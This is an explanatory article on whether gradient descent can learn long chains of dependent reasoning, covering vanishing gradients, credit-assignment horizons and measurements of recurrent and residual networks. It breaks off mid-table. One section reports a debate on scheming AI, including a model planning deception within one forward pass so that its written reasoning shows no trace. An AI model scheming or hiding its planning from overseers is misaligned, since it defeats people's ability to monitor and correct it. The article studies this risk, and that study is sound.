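# Can gradient descent produce deep, multi-step cognition? Vanishing gradients, credit-assignment horizons and the evidence from recurrent and residual networks

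## What is the argument that gradient descent can only learn shallow thinking?

Gradient descent trains almost every modern neural network, including the large language models behind chatbots. It improves a network through many small corrections, which it calculates by passing an error signal backwards through every step of the network's computation. The signal often shrinks on the way. Some people conclude that gradient descent can produce quick associations and rules of thumb, but not long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Others reply that the problem is specific to certain network designs, or that it affects only the training signal and doesn't settle what a trained network can compute.

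### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Its parameters, also known as weights, are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Training also needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model the loss is, roughly, a penalty for giving low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats:

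$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

Backpropagation computes that gradient. A network works in stages, and by the chain rule of calculus, the effect of an early stage on the loss is the effect of that stage on the next, multiplied by the effect of the next on the one after, and so on to the output. Each factor is a Jacobian, a matrix of the derivatives of one stage's outputs with respect to its inputs. When the factors mostly shrink what they multiply, the product approaches zero and the early stages receive almost no correction, a problem known as the vanishing gradient.

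A recurrent network reads a sequence one item per time step and keeps an internal state that it updates at each step. To train one, engineers "unroll" it by laying out one copy of the network per time step, so a hundred-word passage becomes a network a hundred layers deep, with the same parameters in every layer. Backpropagation through these copies is called backpropagation through time, or truncated backpropagation through time if it stops after a fixed number of steps.

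A residual block is a layer, or a small group of layers, that adds its output $f(x)$ to its input $x$, so it passes on $x + f(x)$ rather than $f(x)$ alone. The error signal can then travel back through the $x$ term without passing through $f$. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is a stack of such blocks. Every layer reads from a running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its result to that sum. An operation called attention lets each position in the text draw information from other positions.

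A language model makes one forward pass, a run from input to output, for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps, each depending on the last, it can perform in a single pass. Latent reasoning is reasoning that stays inside the network's activations. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes out as text before answering.

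### What counts as deep

"Deep cognition" is too vague to test. A workable definition is a learned computation with high serial depth. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

A table has numbered slots, each holding the number of another slot. Slot 3 holds 7, slot 7 holds 2, slot 2 holds 9, slot 9 holds 4 and slot 4 holds 6. The task is to start at slot 3, follow five of these pointers and report the last number, which is 6. The obvious method takes five lookups in order, because which slot to open next depends on what the previous slot holds.

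Even in this small case, the depth depends on the method as well as the task. If the table never changes during training, a network can learn the shallow heuristic of memorising that 3 gives 6, which takes one step but fails on any other table. A network that can process every slot at once has a better shortcut. It can work out where two hops lead from each slot, combine those results to find where four hops lead, and then add the fifth hop. This takes three dependent rounds instead of five and works on every table. A right answer is therefore weak evidence of serial depth until someone changes the table and examines how the network reached the answer.

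Discussions of the subject tend to run four quantities together.

| Quantity | What it measures | In the pointer task |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-assignment horizon | How many steps back the training signal still changes what the network learns | With a horizon of two, a wrong answer corrects only the last two lookups |
| Input span | How far back in its input a trained network finds information that affects its output | The distance in the text between the table and the question |
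| Serial depth | The longest chain of dependent steps in the computation | Five lookups, or three rounds by the shortcut |
| Task length | The size of job a system completes, often expressed as hours of skilled human work | Ten thousand separate chains might fill a week, and none would be deeper than five |

A network that retrieves one fact from hundreds of pages back has a long input span but a serial depth of one. A system can finish a long job in many short steps if it keeps notes between them.

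The horizon and the serial depth are the easiest pair to confuse, but they can also differ. Suppose a recurrent network uses the same parameters for all five lookups. A training signal that reaches only the last lookup still improves the shared routine, and so improves the other four. Training with a horizon of one step could then produce a computation of depth five, provided the earlier lookups pass on the slot number in a form the routine can use, which isn't guaranteed. So the fact that the signal reaches back only two steps does not by itself show that the network can think only two steps.

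### Credit assignment paths

Schmidhuber's historical survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) proposes a more exact vocabulary. It starts from the old question of which modifiable components of a learning system deserve credit for a success or blame for a failure. It defines a credit assignment path as a chain of possibly causal links between events in a network, for example from the input through the hidden layers to the output, or from one time step to the next.

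The path's depth is its length counted from the first link with a trainable weight. If all five lookups run through trainable weights, the path has depth five. If an engineer freezes the first four and trains only the last, the depth falls to one, even though the network still performs all five lookups. Schmidhuber gives a real example, a family of recurrent networks in which training changes only the connections to the output units.

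The solution depth is the depth of the deepest path in a run that solves the problem, and the problem depth is the smallest solution depth that a given wiring allows. In a feedforward network, which has no loops, the number of layers after the input limits the problem depth. Recurrent networks generally have no such limit. Schmidhuber asked other specialists where shallow learning ends and deep learning begins, but got no conclusive answer. For his survey, he defined "very deep learning" as having a depth above ten, so the chain of five pointers would not qualify.

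He also distinguished depth from elapsed time and difficulty, which people readily confuse with it. A shallow network that sees a wide window of input can connect events far apart in a sequence. Some networks solve certain deep problems quickly by guessing weights at random, or by training first on shallow problems whose solutions then carry over to deep ones. The second method shows that a long chain need not arise all at once.

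A credit assignment path is a chain of *potential* influence, so its depth shows only how far credit could travel. A residual network of a hundred blocks contains a path at least a hundred links deep, even if most of the blocks add next to nothing. We have to measure how far credit actually travels and how many of the steps are useful.

### The argument and its weak points

No single source here makes the whole argument. This section reconstructs it from different people's claims, several of which come from debates about other questions.

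1. The training signal fades as it passes back over successive steps.
2. Trained recurrent and residual networks show short horizons, as the fading would predict.
3. Multi-step reasoning needs long dependent chains, and training must learn the links jointly, because each is useless without the rest.
4. So gradient descent finds shallow heuristics and misses the long chains.

The first premise is the oldest and the best established. According to the encyclopaedia article *Vanishing gradient problem*, Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis formally identified the fading as the reason early attempts to train deep networks had so little success. By Schmidhuber's account, practitioners had already found by the late 1980s that backpropagation worked poorly in networks of many layers. But the fading depends on the factors in the product, which engineers choose when they design a network, and gradient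 descent does not require those factors to be small. A residual block, for example, changes them by adding a direct route for the signal. Premise 1 therefore holds only for some architectures and settings, so it is not enough to support a conclusion about gradient descent in general.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, give the boldest version of the second premise: "Modern deep neural networks are ensembles of shallower networks." This view is based on the finding that in very deep residual networks, most of the gradient travels along short paths. But each block in a residual network receives the sum of everything the earlier blocks have added, so a late block can build on an early one even when little gradient flows through the two in succession. This differs from the separate, voting networks that the word "ensemble" suggests. Short gradient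 paths are evidence about training, and the depth of the resulting function has to be tested separately. The task also matters, because a network trained on one with a good shallow solution will probably learn a shallow solution, whatever gradient descent might have found on a different task.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which has been defended explicitly. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, a forum essay, argues against the idea that networks would develop internal optimisation, meaning a loop that generates candidate answers and scores them against an objective. The author reasons that gradient descent adjusts each parameter by what would help if nothing else changed, so it cannot assemble parts that are useful only in combination. A transformer also uses each weight once per forward pass. To run a loop, it would have to learn the same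 operation separately at several layers, which the author thinks would be a large coincidence. Genes are different because a single mutation can create a structure that then acts repeatedly.

The author first withdrew the essay after finding a paper in which transformers trained on certain problems learned to run something like gradient descent internally. After rereading the paper, the author partly returned to the original view, because the result concerned a simplified one-layer transformer and very specific problems. The author also concedes that recurrent networks reuse their weights within a pass, so the argument about loops does not cover them.

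A mathematical reply to the claim about joint learning is that gradient descent updates all parameters together, even though it computes each parameter's gradient as if the others were fixed. Suppose success depends on the product of two link strengths, $a$ and $b$. The gradient for $a$ is then proportional to $b$, so it vanishes only if $b$ is exactly zero, which random starting values almost never are. Both links can therefore grow, and strengthening one increases the benefit of strengthening the other.

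By the same reasoning, with five links the gradient for the first is proportional to the product of the other four. If each of those starts at 0.1, that product is 0.0001, so learning can begin, but very slowly, and noise may swamp it. In this toy case, premise 3 becomes a claim about how much training is needed rather than about what is impossible. Including one-pointer and two-pointer questions in the training data would reduce that amount a good deal, because the first links would then improve performance on their own.

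Even if all three premises held for a single forward pass, the conclusion would not follow for a whole system. A language model could write down the slot it had reached, read that text back on the next pass and continue from there. It would then follow the chain of five pointers as a series of short computations, with the intermediate results stored in the text. Establishing statement 4 for whole systems would also require showing that training cannot teach a model to use such notes well.

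### What hangs on it for forecasts

If gradient descent itself causes the limit, larger models and more data won't remove it, and forecasts for the arrival of highly capable AI should be later by however long it takes to find another training method. A change of design could remove the limit within a few years if it comes from particular architectures instead.

A 2025 exchange over the forum essay *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking* concerned this choice. The essayist thought the necessary advances were more than ten years away, while a respondent expected them within the decade. The respondent wrote that models can already use their chain of thought to make progress that a single forward pass does not allow, and that companies will invest in recurrent designs if that is not enough.

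The essayist granted that almost any architecture would work if scaled up enough, but doubted that recurrence alone would be the answer. On this view, each deep problem has an exponentially large space of possibilities, and there is no general way to explore it efficiently. A system that solved a new one would have to repeat the kind of effort that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, spent playing against itself during training. Go is a favourable case because a computer can simulate the game, which isn't possible for most real problems.

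Unlike the argument about fading gradients, this one rests on the resources that search requires, and it would hold even if the error signal reached every layer at full strength. It neither depends on premises 1 to 3 nor supports them. The essayist also believed that language models mostly reuse insights already present in their training data, but labeled this a "gut feel" and was referring to the models of that time.

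### The dispute over hidden planning

The question also matters in the debate about scheming, where an AI would behave well during training so as to gain power later for its own ends. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines this possibility at length. The most worrying form would be planning inside one forward pass, because no written text would reveal it. Whether training could produce such planning depends partly on how many dependent steps the planning requires.

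Belrose and Pope give the shallowness of networks as one of several brief reasons to doubt that models will scheme. They argue that scheming seems to involve chains of if-then reasoning, which shallow networks would have difficulty implementing. A commenter answered that this might rule out scheming within a single pass of a current model, but not in deployed systems, which chain many passes together. The reply was that chaining makes no difference, because training has shaped each pass to imitate patterns in the data, and a model will scheme only where the data make scheming likely. The commenter also argued that a bias strong enough to prevent scheming would, to some degree, prevent valuable work. That seems right for any argument that rests on serial depth alone, because a limit on dependent steps applies to honest and dishonest plans alike and favours honesty only if dishonesty takes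 more steps.

Another comment under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* addressed that difference by contrasting two ways of deciding which programs a learning process will favour. A Solomonoff prior favours programs with short descriptions, however long they take to run. A speed prior also penalises running time. It therefore makes deception less likely, since a deceptive system has to do extra computation to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. The commenter accepted this as evidence against deception but thought it might be negligible, because anyone who assumes a powerful AI has already assumed that training overcame the bias against long-term planning. The other person in the exchange acknowledged having assumed that deep networks behave more as a speed prior would predict.

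A critic of Carlsmith's report tried to explain why there might be a bias towards shallowness. Suppose that either one circuit of depth $n$ or two parallel circuits of depth $n/2$ could solve a problem, with the same number of parameters. More parameter settings implement the parallel solution, because its two circuits can sit at various layers relative to each other, while the parts of the serial circuit must stay in order. This comparison assumes that the problem splits into independent halves. When following pointers, the second half of the chain cannot start until the first has produced a slot number, unless the network does extra computation to trace the pointers from every slot.

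The same critic also argued that because credit assignment makes long-term goals hard to instil on purpose, they are unlikely to form by accident. Carlsmith replied that he wanted to see arguments that these difficulties actively count against "beyond-episode" goals in models that already pursue goals of some kind. Beyond-episode goals extend past the period that training directly rewards. He added that developers might deliberately train for long-term goals, and that he thought scheming more likely if they did. He wrote that being confident that short training episodes never give rise to longer goals would be a significant source of comfort.

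His request concerns credit across time, from a reward back to earlier actions, whereas the claim about shallow ensembles concerns credit across layers. Evidence about one does not settle the other, because a network could have ample depth in each pass and still receive no reward for anything that happens next week. A short span of reward also does not by itself determine how a goal will generalise once the system operates for longer, which is the step Carlsmith found missing.

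Forum writers have also argued about whether an elaborate plan would take too many steps for a transformer to carry out in one pass. Sceptics point out that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot multiply integers of arbitrary length in one pass, even though multiplication would directly help it predict text. They think it would be strange if the same pass came to hold an elaborate plan that training rewards far less directly. Others reply that a deceptive plan may need far fewer steps than a long multiplication, perhaps about six, and that language models already predict conversations in which one person deceives another.

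If gradient descent can only learn shallow thinking, a scheming model would have to do its serious planning in writing, where people can look for it. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* reports that the written reasoning of current models shows no trace of scheming in ordinary training environments, even for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose training put no pressure on that reasoning to appear harmless. It attributes this partly to human-like habits learned from pretraining text, which make it very unlikely that a helpful agent is secretly scheming. However, if a model can hold a six-step plan within one forward pass, its written reasoning would show no trace of that plan.

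## Why does the training signal fade over many steps?

The argument's first premise, that the training signal fades with distance, comes from repeated multiplication. Suppose a recurrent network gives an answer at step $T$. Write $L_T$ for the loss on that answer and $x_t$ for the network's state at an earlier step $t$. The gradient with respect to that state is then a product with one Jacobian for each step in between:

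$$\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial L_T}{\partial x_T}\; J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial x_i}{\partial x_{i-1}}$$

If the relevant event happened fifty steps before the answer, the signal has to pass through fifty Jacobians.

### A single repeated factor

In the simplest case the state is one number, and each step multiplies it by a weight $w$. The whole product is then $w^{T-t}$.

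| Factor per step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | 13,781 |

If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, the signal halves about every seven steps. At 0.99, it halves about every 69. At 1.1, it grows without limit (the exploding gradient). Only a factor of exactly 1 leaves the signal unchanged, and over many steps even a small departure from 1 has a large effect.

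### The conditions for whole networks

A real network's state is a list of numbers, so each Jacobian is a matrix. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, analysed a standard recurrent network:

$$x_t = W\sigma(x_{t-1}) + W_{in}u_t + b$$

Here $u_t$ is the input, $b$ is a constant and $W$ is the recurrent weight matrix, which carries the state from one step to the next. The function $\sigma$ squashes each number into a limited range. The Jacobian of a step is $W$ multiplied by the slopes of $\sigma$ at the current state.

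The largest singular value of a matrix, $\lambda_1$, is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. If the slope of $\sigma$ never exceeds $\gamma$, one step can multiply the length of the error signal by at most $\lambda_1\gamma$, and $n$ steps by at most $(\lambda_1\gamma)^n$. So $\lambda_1 < 1/\gamma$ is *sufficient* for the gradient to vanish. This threshold is 1 for the tanh function, where $\gamma = 1$, and 4 for the sigmoid function, where $\gamma = 1/4$. A sigmoid network with $\lambda_1 = 2$ therefore loses at least half the signal at every step, and has at most a thousandth of it left after ten.

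The condition $\lambda_1 > 1/\gamma$ is necessary but not sufficient for the gradient to explode, because the error signal may not point in the direction that $W$ stretches, and the slopes of $\sigma$ are usually below their maximum.

The training signal can fade even when a neuron's recurrent weight is above 1. For example, a single tanh neuron might feed its output back to itself with a weight of 1.25. Near zero, where tanh is steepest, each step multiplies the signal by about 1.25. But without outside input, the neuron drifts away from zero and settles at an output of about 0.71 or −0.71. The curve is flatter there, so each step multiplies the signal by only 0.62, and about 0.00007 of it remains after twenty steps.

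Many accounts state these conditions using eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the special directions that it doesn't turn. The 2012 preprint by Pascanu and colleagues did so too, and the 2013 version replaced them with singular values for networks with a squashing function. The difference matters over short spans. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

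has no eigenvalue above 0.9, yet its largest singular value is about 1.53. When it multiplies itself repeatedly, the top right entry climbs to 3.9 after ten steps before falling to 0.29 after fifty. In a linear network, eigenvalues below 1 guarantee that the signal vanishes eventually. They don't guarantee that it shrinks from the start.

### Why learning doesn't stop

Training adjusts parameters, not states. Because a recurrent network reuses its parameters, their gradient is a sum, with one term for each step at which they acted:

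$$\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{t \le T} \frac{\partial L_T}{\partial x_T}\,\frac{\partial x_T}{\partial x_t}\,\frac{\partial^{+} x_t}{\partial \theta}$$

The last factor is the immediate effect of the parameters on the state at step $t$, with the previous state held fixed. The middle factor, the product of Jacobians, is the one that shrinks with distance.

If each step back multiplies the signal by 0.9 and the immediate effects are all the same size, the ten most recent steps in a long sequence supply 65% of the total, and everything fifty or more steps back supplies about half a percent. The gradient is still large and the network keeps learning, but almost entirely from short-range relationships. A higher learning rate won't fix this, because it enlarges every term equally. Training also estimates the gradient from samples of data, so random variation in the recent terms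 can easily be larger than an entire distant term.

### Hochreiter's analysis

In *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, Hochreiter (1991) asked why networks took so long to learn to retain information. He traced the error backwards along each path between units. Each path contributes a product of weights and activation-function slopes, and the total is the sum of these products.

He then estimated the size of that total for random weights. The initial weights in his experiments averaged 0.1 in size, and he took 0.22 as the average slope of the sigmoid, so a single path keeps 2.2% of the error per step. The huge number of paths through a network of 16 units have random signs, so they largely cancel. By his formula, each further step back leaves about 9% of the error, and five further steps reduce it by a factor of nearly 200,000.

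The product of weights and slopes shrinks or grows exponentially with the number of steps, so it is hard to keep near 1. Hochreiter noted that people start training with weights near zero to avoid extreme values, which makes the product tiny and learning slow. If a weight has too strong an effect, each correction overshoots and training becomes unstable. He proposed either shortening the input by removing whatever the network could already predict, or building units through which the error flows at constant strength. Later gated networks use the second idea.

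### The conflict between storing and learning

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, found a problem that better starting weights don't solve, because it arises even when a network's weights let it remember. They wanted a system that could store information for any length of time, resist noise and learn in reasonable time, and they argued that the first two aims conflict with the third.

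1. A network can store one bit by having two attractors, which are states that it drifts towards when left alone. The bit is which attractor the state is near.
2. Irrelevant inputs keep nudging the state. If the network enlarges these nudges, a small uncertainty grows exponentially and can carry the state to the wrong attractor. To keep the bit safe, the network has to shrink them.
3. Shrinking a nudge means that a small change in one state causes a smaller change in the next. The Jacobians are contracting.
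4. The gradient is a product of the same Jacobians, so it tends to zero as the storage time grows.

Resistance to noise means that small changes in an early state make no difference later. The gradient measures only the effect of very small changes, so it fades even though a large change in the early state could still move the network to the other attractor and flip the bit.

Bengio and colleagues described why the detector is hard to train in a network with two parts, one that detects an event and one that stores the result. Before the storage part works, the detector's output has almost no influence on the final error, so the detector gets almost no correction. Once the storage part works reliably, small changes in its state shrink at each step, so the correction fades as it passes backward through those steps.

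Their proof covers attractors that pull in nearby states, including cycles. They left chaotic attractors as an open question. If only some of the units hold the bit, gradients can still pass through the others, but those gradients carry little information about when to store it. A unit that copies its value with a factor of exactly 1 also avoids the conflict in its original form, since it neither contracts nor expands. Noise then accumulates in the unit unless something keeps it out, as the gates do in a gated network.

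### The latching experiments

The same paper studied the problem with a nearly minimal task. The network reads a sequence and must decide at the end which of two classes it belongs to. Only the first few inputs indicate the class, and the rest are random noise.

The network was a single tanh neuron connected to itself. To make the task easier, the experimenters removed the need to recognise the class and let gradient descent choose the neuron's first few inputs directly. Gradient descent only had to find inputs that pushed the neuron firmly towards +0.8 for one class and −0.8 for the other. If it can't do this, it can't train a separate detector to supply the right inputs either.

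The first experiment used sequences of 20 steps with three adjustable inputs, and ran 18 trials for each combination of starting weight and noise level. Training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the starting weight was small. The second experiment fixed the noise variance at 0.2 and the starting weight at 1.25, then lengthened the sequences until success became extremely rare.

Some of the failures in the second result may have occurred because the neuron couldn't hold the bit, rather than because the training signal faded on its way back. A neuron of this kind is certain to keep its bit only if every input stays below a threshold set by its weight. For a weight of 1.25 the threshold is about 0.08, whereas noise with a variance of 0.2 has a typical size of 0.45. Training adjusted only the inputs in this test, so it couldn't raise the threshold.

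Further experiments in the paper largely resolve this concern. They used weaker noise or none, made the self-connection trainable too, and compared gradient descent with other ways of searching for good parameters. Standard backpropagation got worse as the sequences grew longer. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts one that increases the error, performed well on this task and on two harder ones, so good solutions existed and gradient descent was failing to find them. Simulated annealing did need about ten times as much training as the other methods.

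Bengio and colleagues also tried to rebalance the gradient by treating each time step's contribution separately and making larger updates where the error surface was flatter. This seemed to work better than ordinary backpropagation, but its performance also deteriorated as the sequences grew longer.

### Exploding gradients and clipping

Exploding gradients are easier to treat than vanishing ones. Pascanu and colleagues illustrated the problem with a single sigmoid unit that had to reach a target after 50 steps. The error changes gradually across most values of the unit's weight and bias, but in one place it rises very steeply. A gradient computed there is enormous, and the resulting step can move the parameters far away and undo earlier learning.

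Gradient clipping limits the length of the step. If the gradient $g$ is longer than a chosen threshold $c$, training replaces it with

$$g \leftarrow \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\, g$$

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set threshold without changing its direction. With a threshold of 1, a gradient of length 117 becomes a gradient of length 1. Pascanu and colleagues found that clipping reduced the error from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character on a test of predicting the next character in English text. It also reduced the error on the training data, which suggests that it helped the network learn rather than just preventing it from memorising.

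Clipping can't restore a signal that has vanished, because it scales every term in the sum equally, so the distant terms stay just as small relative to the recent ones. The same researchers showed this with a task in which a network sees one of two symbols at the start of a sequence and one of the same two in the middle, then has to report both in order at the end. Clipping raised the success rate on short sequences, but beyond 20 steps gradient descent failed with or without it.

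*FlashRNN* (2024), which presents a library for running traditional recurrent networks quickly, notes that gradients can still explode in principle but that this is rarely a limitation. The library can clip the gradient after every time step, which adds some noise. It can also set the part of the gradient that passes through the recurrent matrix to zero. Training then runs faster but typically converges less well, so that part is evidently still useful.

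### When every layer has its own matrix

A recurrent network applies the same weight matrix at every step, so if the matrix shrinks the training signal along some direction at one step, it will tend to do so again at the next, and the shrinkage compounds. An ordinary feedforward network has a different matrix in each layer, so one layer can stretch what another has shrunk.

*Random Walk Initialization for Training Very Deep Feedforward Networks* (Sussillo and Abbott, 2014) analyzes how the gradient's length changes across layers in networks with random starting weights. Each layer multiplies the length by some factor, which adds a step to its logarithm. When the layers' matrices are independent, these steps go up or down at random. With the right scale for the weights, the steps average zero, so the logarithm wanders instead of falling steadily. Its typical distance from the starting point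 grows with the square root of the depth and is smaller in networks with wider layers.

In a linear network with 100 layers of 100 units each, and with random, independent weights at the correct scale, the gradient typically grows or shrinks by a factor of about two overall. If each layer instead multiplied it by 0.9, it would shrink to 0.00003 of its original size. Depth alone therefore doesn't make the signal vanish, although this calculation applies only to the start of training, because the weights don't stay random and independent afterwards.

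### Gradients that keep their size but lose their usefulness

Preserving the gradient's size isn't enough, as Balduzzi and colleagues showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017). They studied feedforward networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. With well-scaled random weights, the gradients in such a network keep a reasonable size at any depth. But the correlation between the gradients for two different inputs roughly halves with each layer. After 24 layers, less than a ten-millionth of it remains, and the gradient plotted across neighbouring inputs looks like white noise.

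Gradient descent needs these gradients to agree to some extent. It averages them over many examples, and unrelated gradients mostly cancel. It also takes steps of finite size, which rely on the slope being similar a short distance away. In a shattered network, a correction that helps with one input provides very little information about what would help with another.

The effect depends on the network's design and starting weights. Balduzzi and colleagues found that correlations decay much more slowly in networks with skip connections, the direct routes in residual blocks. They also devised starting weights that make the network behave like a linear one at first. In preliminary experiments, these weights let them train very deep networks without skip connections.

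### What the mathematics leaves open

The singular-value conditions describe a network with particular weights, and training changes the weights, so the starting horizon is not a fixed limit. If the factor by which a memory unit scales the signal at each step rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the distance over which the signal halves grows about tenfold. A network can begin to raise this factor by learning to remember something useful from a few steps back, and the longer reach then lets it learn from more distant events.

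Bengio and colleagues found that when they began with short sequences, the network quickly settled into the right region of its parameters, both on the latching task and on one that asked whether a sequence had an odd number of ones. They concluded that gradient descent becomes increasingly inefficient as the span grows, not that training is impossible. Their dilemma applies to every network that stores a bit in the way they describe, whatever its weights. But it doesn't rule out learning to store the bit before the gradient fades, and a network that already solves its task no longer needs a strong training signal. The difficulty is greatest when the training data contain no short version of the problem.

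Changing what gradient descent minimises can also help it learn dependencies across more steps. Pascanu and colleagues added a penalty for any growth or shrinkage of the error signal as it passed back through a step. Clipping had failed on the symbol-order task beyond 20 steps, but with the penalty an ordinary recurrent network succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps. It also handled sequences twice as long as those in its training. However, the task only requires the network to remember two symbols, so it needs very little serial depth even when the sequences are long.

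## How far back do trained recurrent networks use their past?

Training can lengthen a recurrent network's initial horizon. The argument's second premise, that horizons stay short in practice, therefore has to be tested by measuring fully trained networks. Most of these measurements date from 2018 and 2019. They mainly concern small language models built from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), recurrent networks with gates that protect what they store.

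### Cutting off and scrambling the distant past

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, trained LSTMs on two datasets, 0.9 million tokens of *Wall Street Journal* articles and 2.1 million tokens of Wikipedia. They then altered the trained networks' input and measured how much worse the predictions became, using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 60 is equivalent to choosing among 60 equally likely words.

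A network's perplexity came within about 1% of its full-context value when it saw only the last 150 tokens of the news articles or the last 250 of Wikipedia. Predicting determiners such as "the" took only the last 10 tokens, while common words took about 50 and rare words more than 200.

Word order mattered over a much shorter span. Shuffling the words within a 20-token window made little difference unless the window covered the 20 most recent tokens, about the length of a sentence. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect. Replacing those distant words with random text made the predictions worse, so the network was using them, but only as a rough indication of the topic.

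Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether the network copies words from earlier text. For words that had last appeared more than 50 tokens back, deleting the earlier appearances raised perplexity by 2%, while deleting all the text beyond 50 tokens raised it by 12%. The network was evidently predicting these words from the general subject matter. For words that had appeared more recently, deleting the earlier appearances raised perplexity by almost 9%, more than the roughly 3.5% from deleting all the distant text.

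A network that remembers only the topic from a hundred words back can't follow a table of pointers that appeared there, because each lookup needs an exact number. But news articles and encyclopaedia entries seldom require such exact recall, so these results don't show the limit of what an LSTM could learn.

A fixed 1% threshold also makes models hard to compare, since a model that already predicts well from a short context has less room to improve. *Relative effective context length* deals with this by measuring every model in a group against the same baseline, the group's best result with a short context. On a Wikipedia collection of 103 million tokens, an LSTM scored 200 words over all predictions and 400 over the hardest tenth. Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its activations for earlier text so that it can attend to them, scored 700 and 900. Khandelwal and colleagues also found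 an overall figure of 200 words for an LSTM, with about a fiftieth of the data or less, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

### Training in short segments

Engineers rarely backpropagate through a whole document, because the memory and time required grow with its length. In truncated backpropagation through time, as people usually practise it, a training program cuts the text into segments of, say, 50 tokens and works through them in order:

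1. It starts each segment from the state that the network reached at the end of the previous one.
2. It runs the network over the 50 tokens and adds up the losses.
3. It backpropagates from those losses to the start of the segment and stops there, treating the incoming state as a fixed input.
4. It updates the parameters and passes the final state on to the next segment.

The error signal stops at the boundary between segments, although the network's state carries over. An error on the last token of a segment can correct what the network did up to 50 steps earlier, while an error on the first token can correct only a single step. The average reach is about 25 steps.

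Such a network can still carry information much further than 50 steps, because it uses the same parameters at every step. If tracking a topic for 30 steps improves predictions within a segment, training strengthens the mechanism that tracks it, and that mechanism keeps working after the segment ends. The network also learns to use the incoming state, which may contain traces of much earlier text. Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTMs were trained on segments of about 70 tokens but used about 200 tokens of context.

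The procedure fails when the stored information is never useful within the segment where it was stored. If a code word only ever matters 200 tokens later, no error signal reaches the step where the network should have stored it.

Johnston's (2024) doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Learning Sequential Patterns with Recurrent Neural Networks*, describes a network that remembered an input for far longer than its training required. The network had four units, read a random sequence of +1s and −1s, and had to report the 23rd. Johnston trained it on 40-step sequences, so it had to hold the answer for 17 steps. Johnston then froze the recurrent weights and trained only a new output layer on longer sequences. At 800 steps the error was still below 1%, so the network was holding the answer for 777 steps.

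The gradient didn't vanish over those longer sequences either. Johnston infers that the network wasn't storing its bit in the kind of attractor that Bengio and colleagues analysed, where resistance to noise makes the gradient vanish.

Transformer-XL also benefits from text beyond its training horizon. Its gradients ran back only 128 tokens in one set of experiments, yet letting attention reach up to 640 tokens at test time improved its predictions. But the short horizon still limits its performance. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) compares Transformer-XL with a design whose attention can in theory reach equally far, but whose gradients can pass between several blocks of text. That design used more context in practice and had a lower perplexity.

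The same paper reports cases in which its recurrent model correctly predicted information that had appeared more than 60,000 tokens earlier. These are individual successes, so they don't establish an average span. Each recurrent step also covers a whole block of tokens, so the chain of steps is much shorter than the distance in tokens.

Extra training objectives can make up for a very short backpropagation horizon. *Learning Longer-term Dependencies in RNNs with Auxiliary Losses* (2018) adds unsupervised objectives, which don't need labelled answers, when training LSTMs. Backpropagating the main loss through only a few steps was then enough in experiments with sequences of up to 16,000 elements.

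### When a finite window is enough

Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, approached the question mathematically. They call a recurrent network stable if, whenever it reads the same input from two different states, the gap between those states shrinks by at least a fixed factor:

$$\lVert \phi(h,x)-\phi(h',x)\rVert \le \lambda\,\lVert h-h'\rVert, \qquad \lambda<1$$

Here $\phi$ is the update that turns a state $h$ and an input $x$ into the next state.

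Suppose that one copy of a stable network has read a whole document, while another starts from a blank state and reads only the last $k$ tokens. The two states may differ a good deal at first, but every token that both copies read brings them closer. They end up within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other if

$$k \ge \log_{1/\lambda}\frac{C}{(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon}$$

where $C$ limits how far a single input can move the state. With $C = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a window of 66 tokens is enough when $\lambda = 0.9$, and 917 when $\lambda = 0.99$. The copy with the window is in effect a feedforward network of $k$ layers that share their weights.

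It was harder to prove that the two versions also learn the same thing. Their gradients differ only slightly, but slight differences could build up over thousands of updates. Miller and Hardt showed that the differences don't build up if the size of the updates falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ counts the updates. The window then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of updates. However, this result includes a factor that can grow as $1/(1-\lambda)^3$, which is 1,000 when $\lambda = 0.9$. The theorem may therefore guarantee a match only for windows thousands of steps long, even where a much shorter one would work.

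They then tested how much performance networks lose when forced to be stable. They tuned ordinary networks for four tasks, then retrained them with the same settings and a constraint that enforced stability.

| Task and measure | Simple network, unconstrained | Simple network, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
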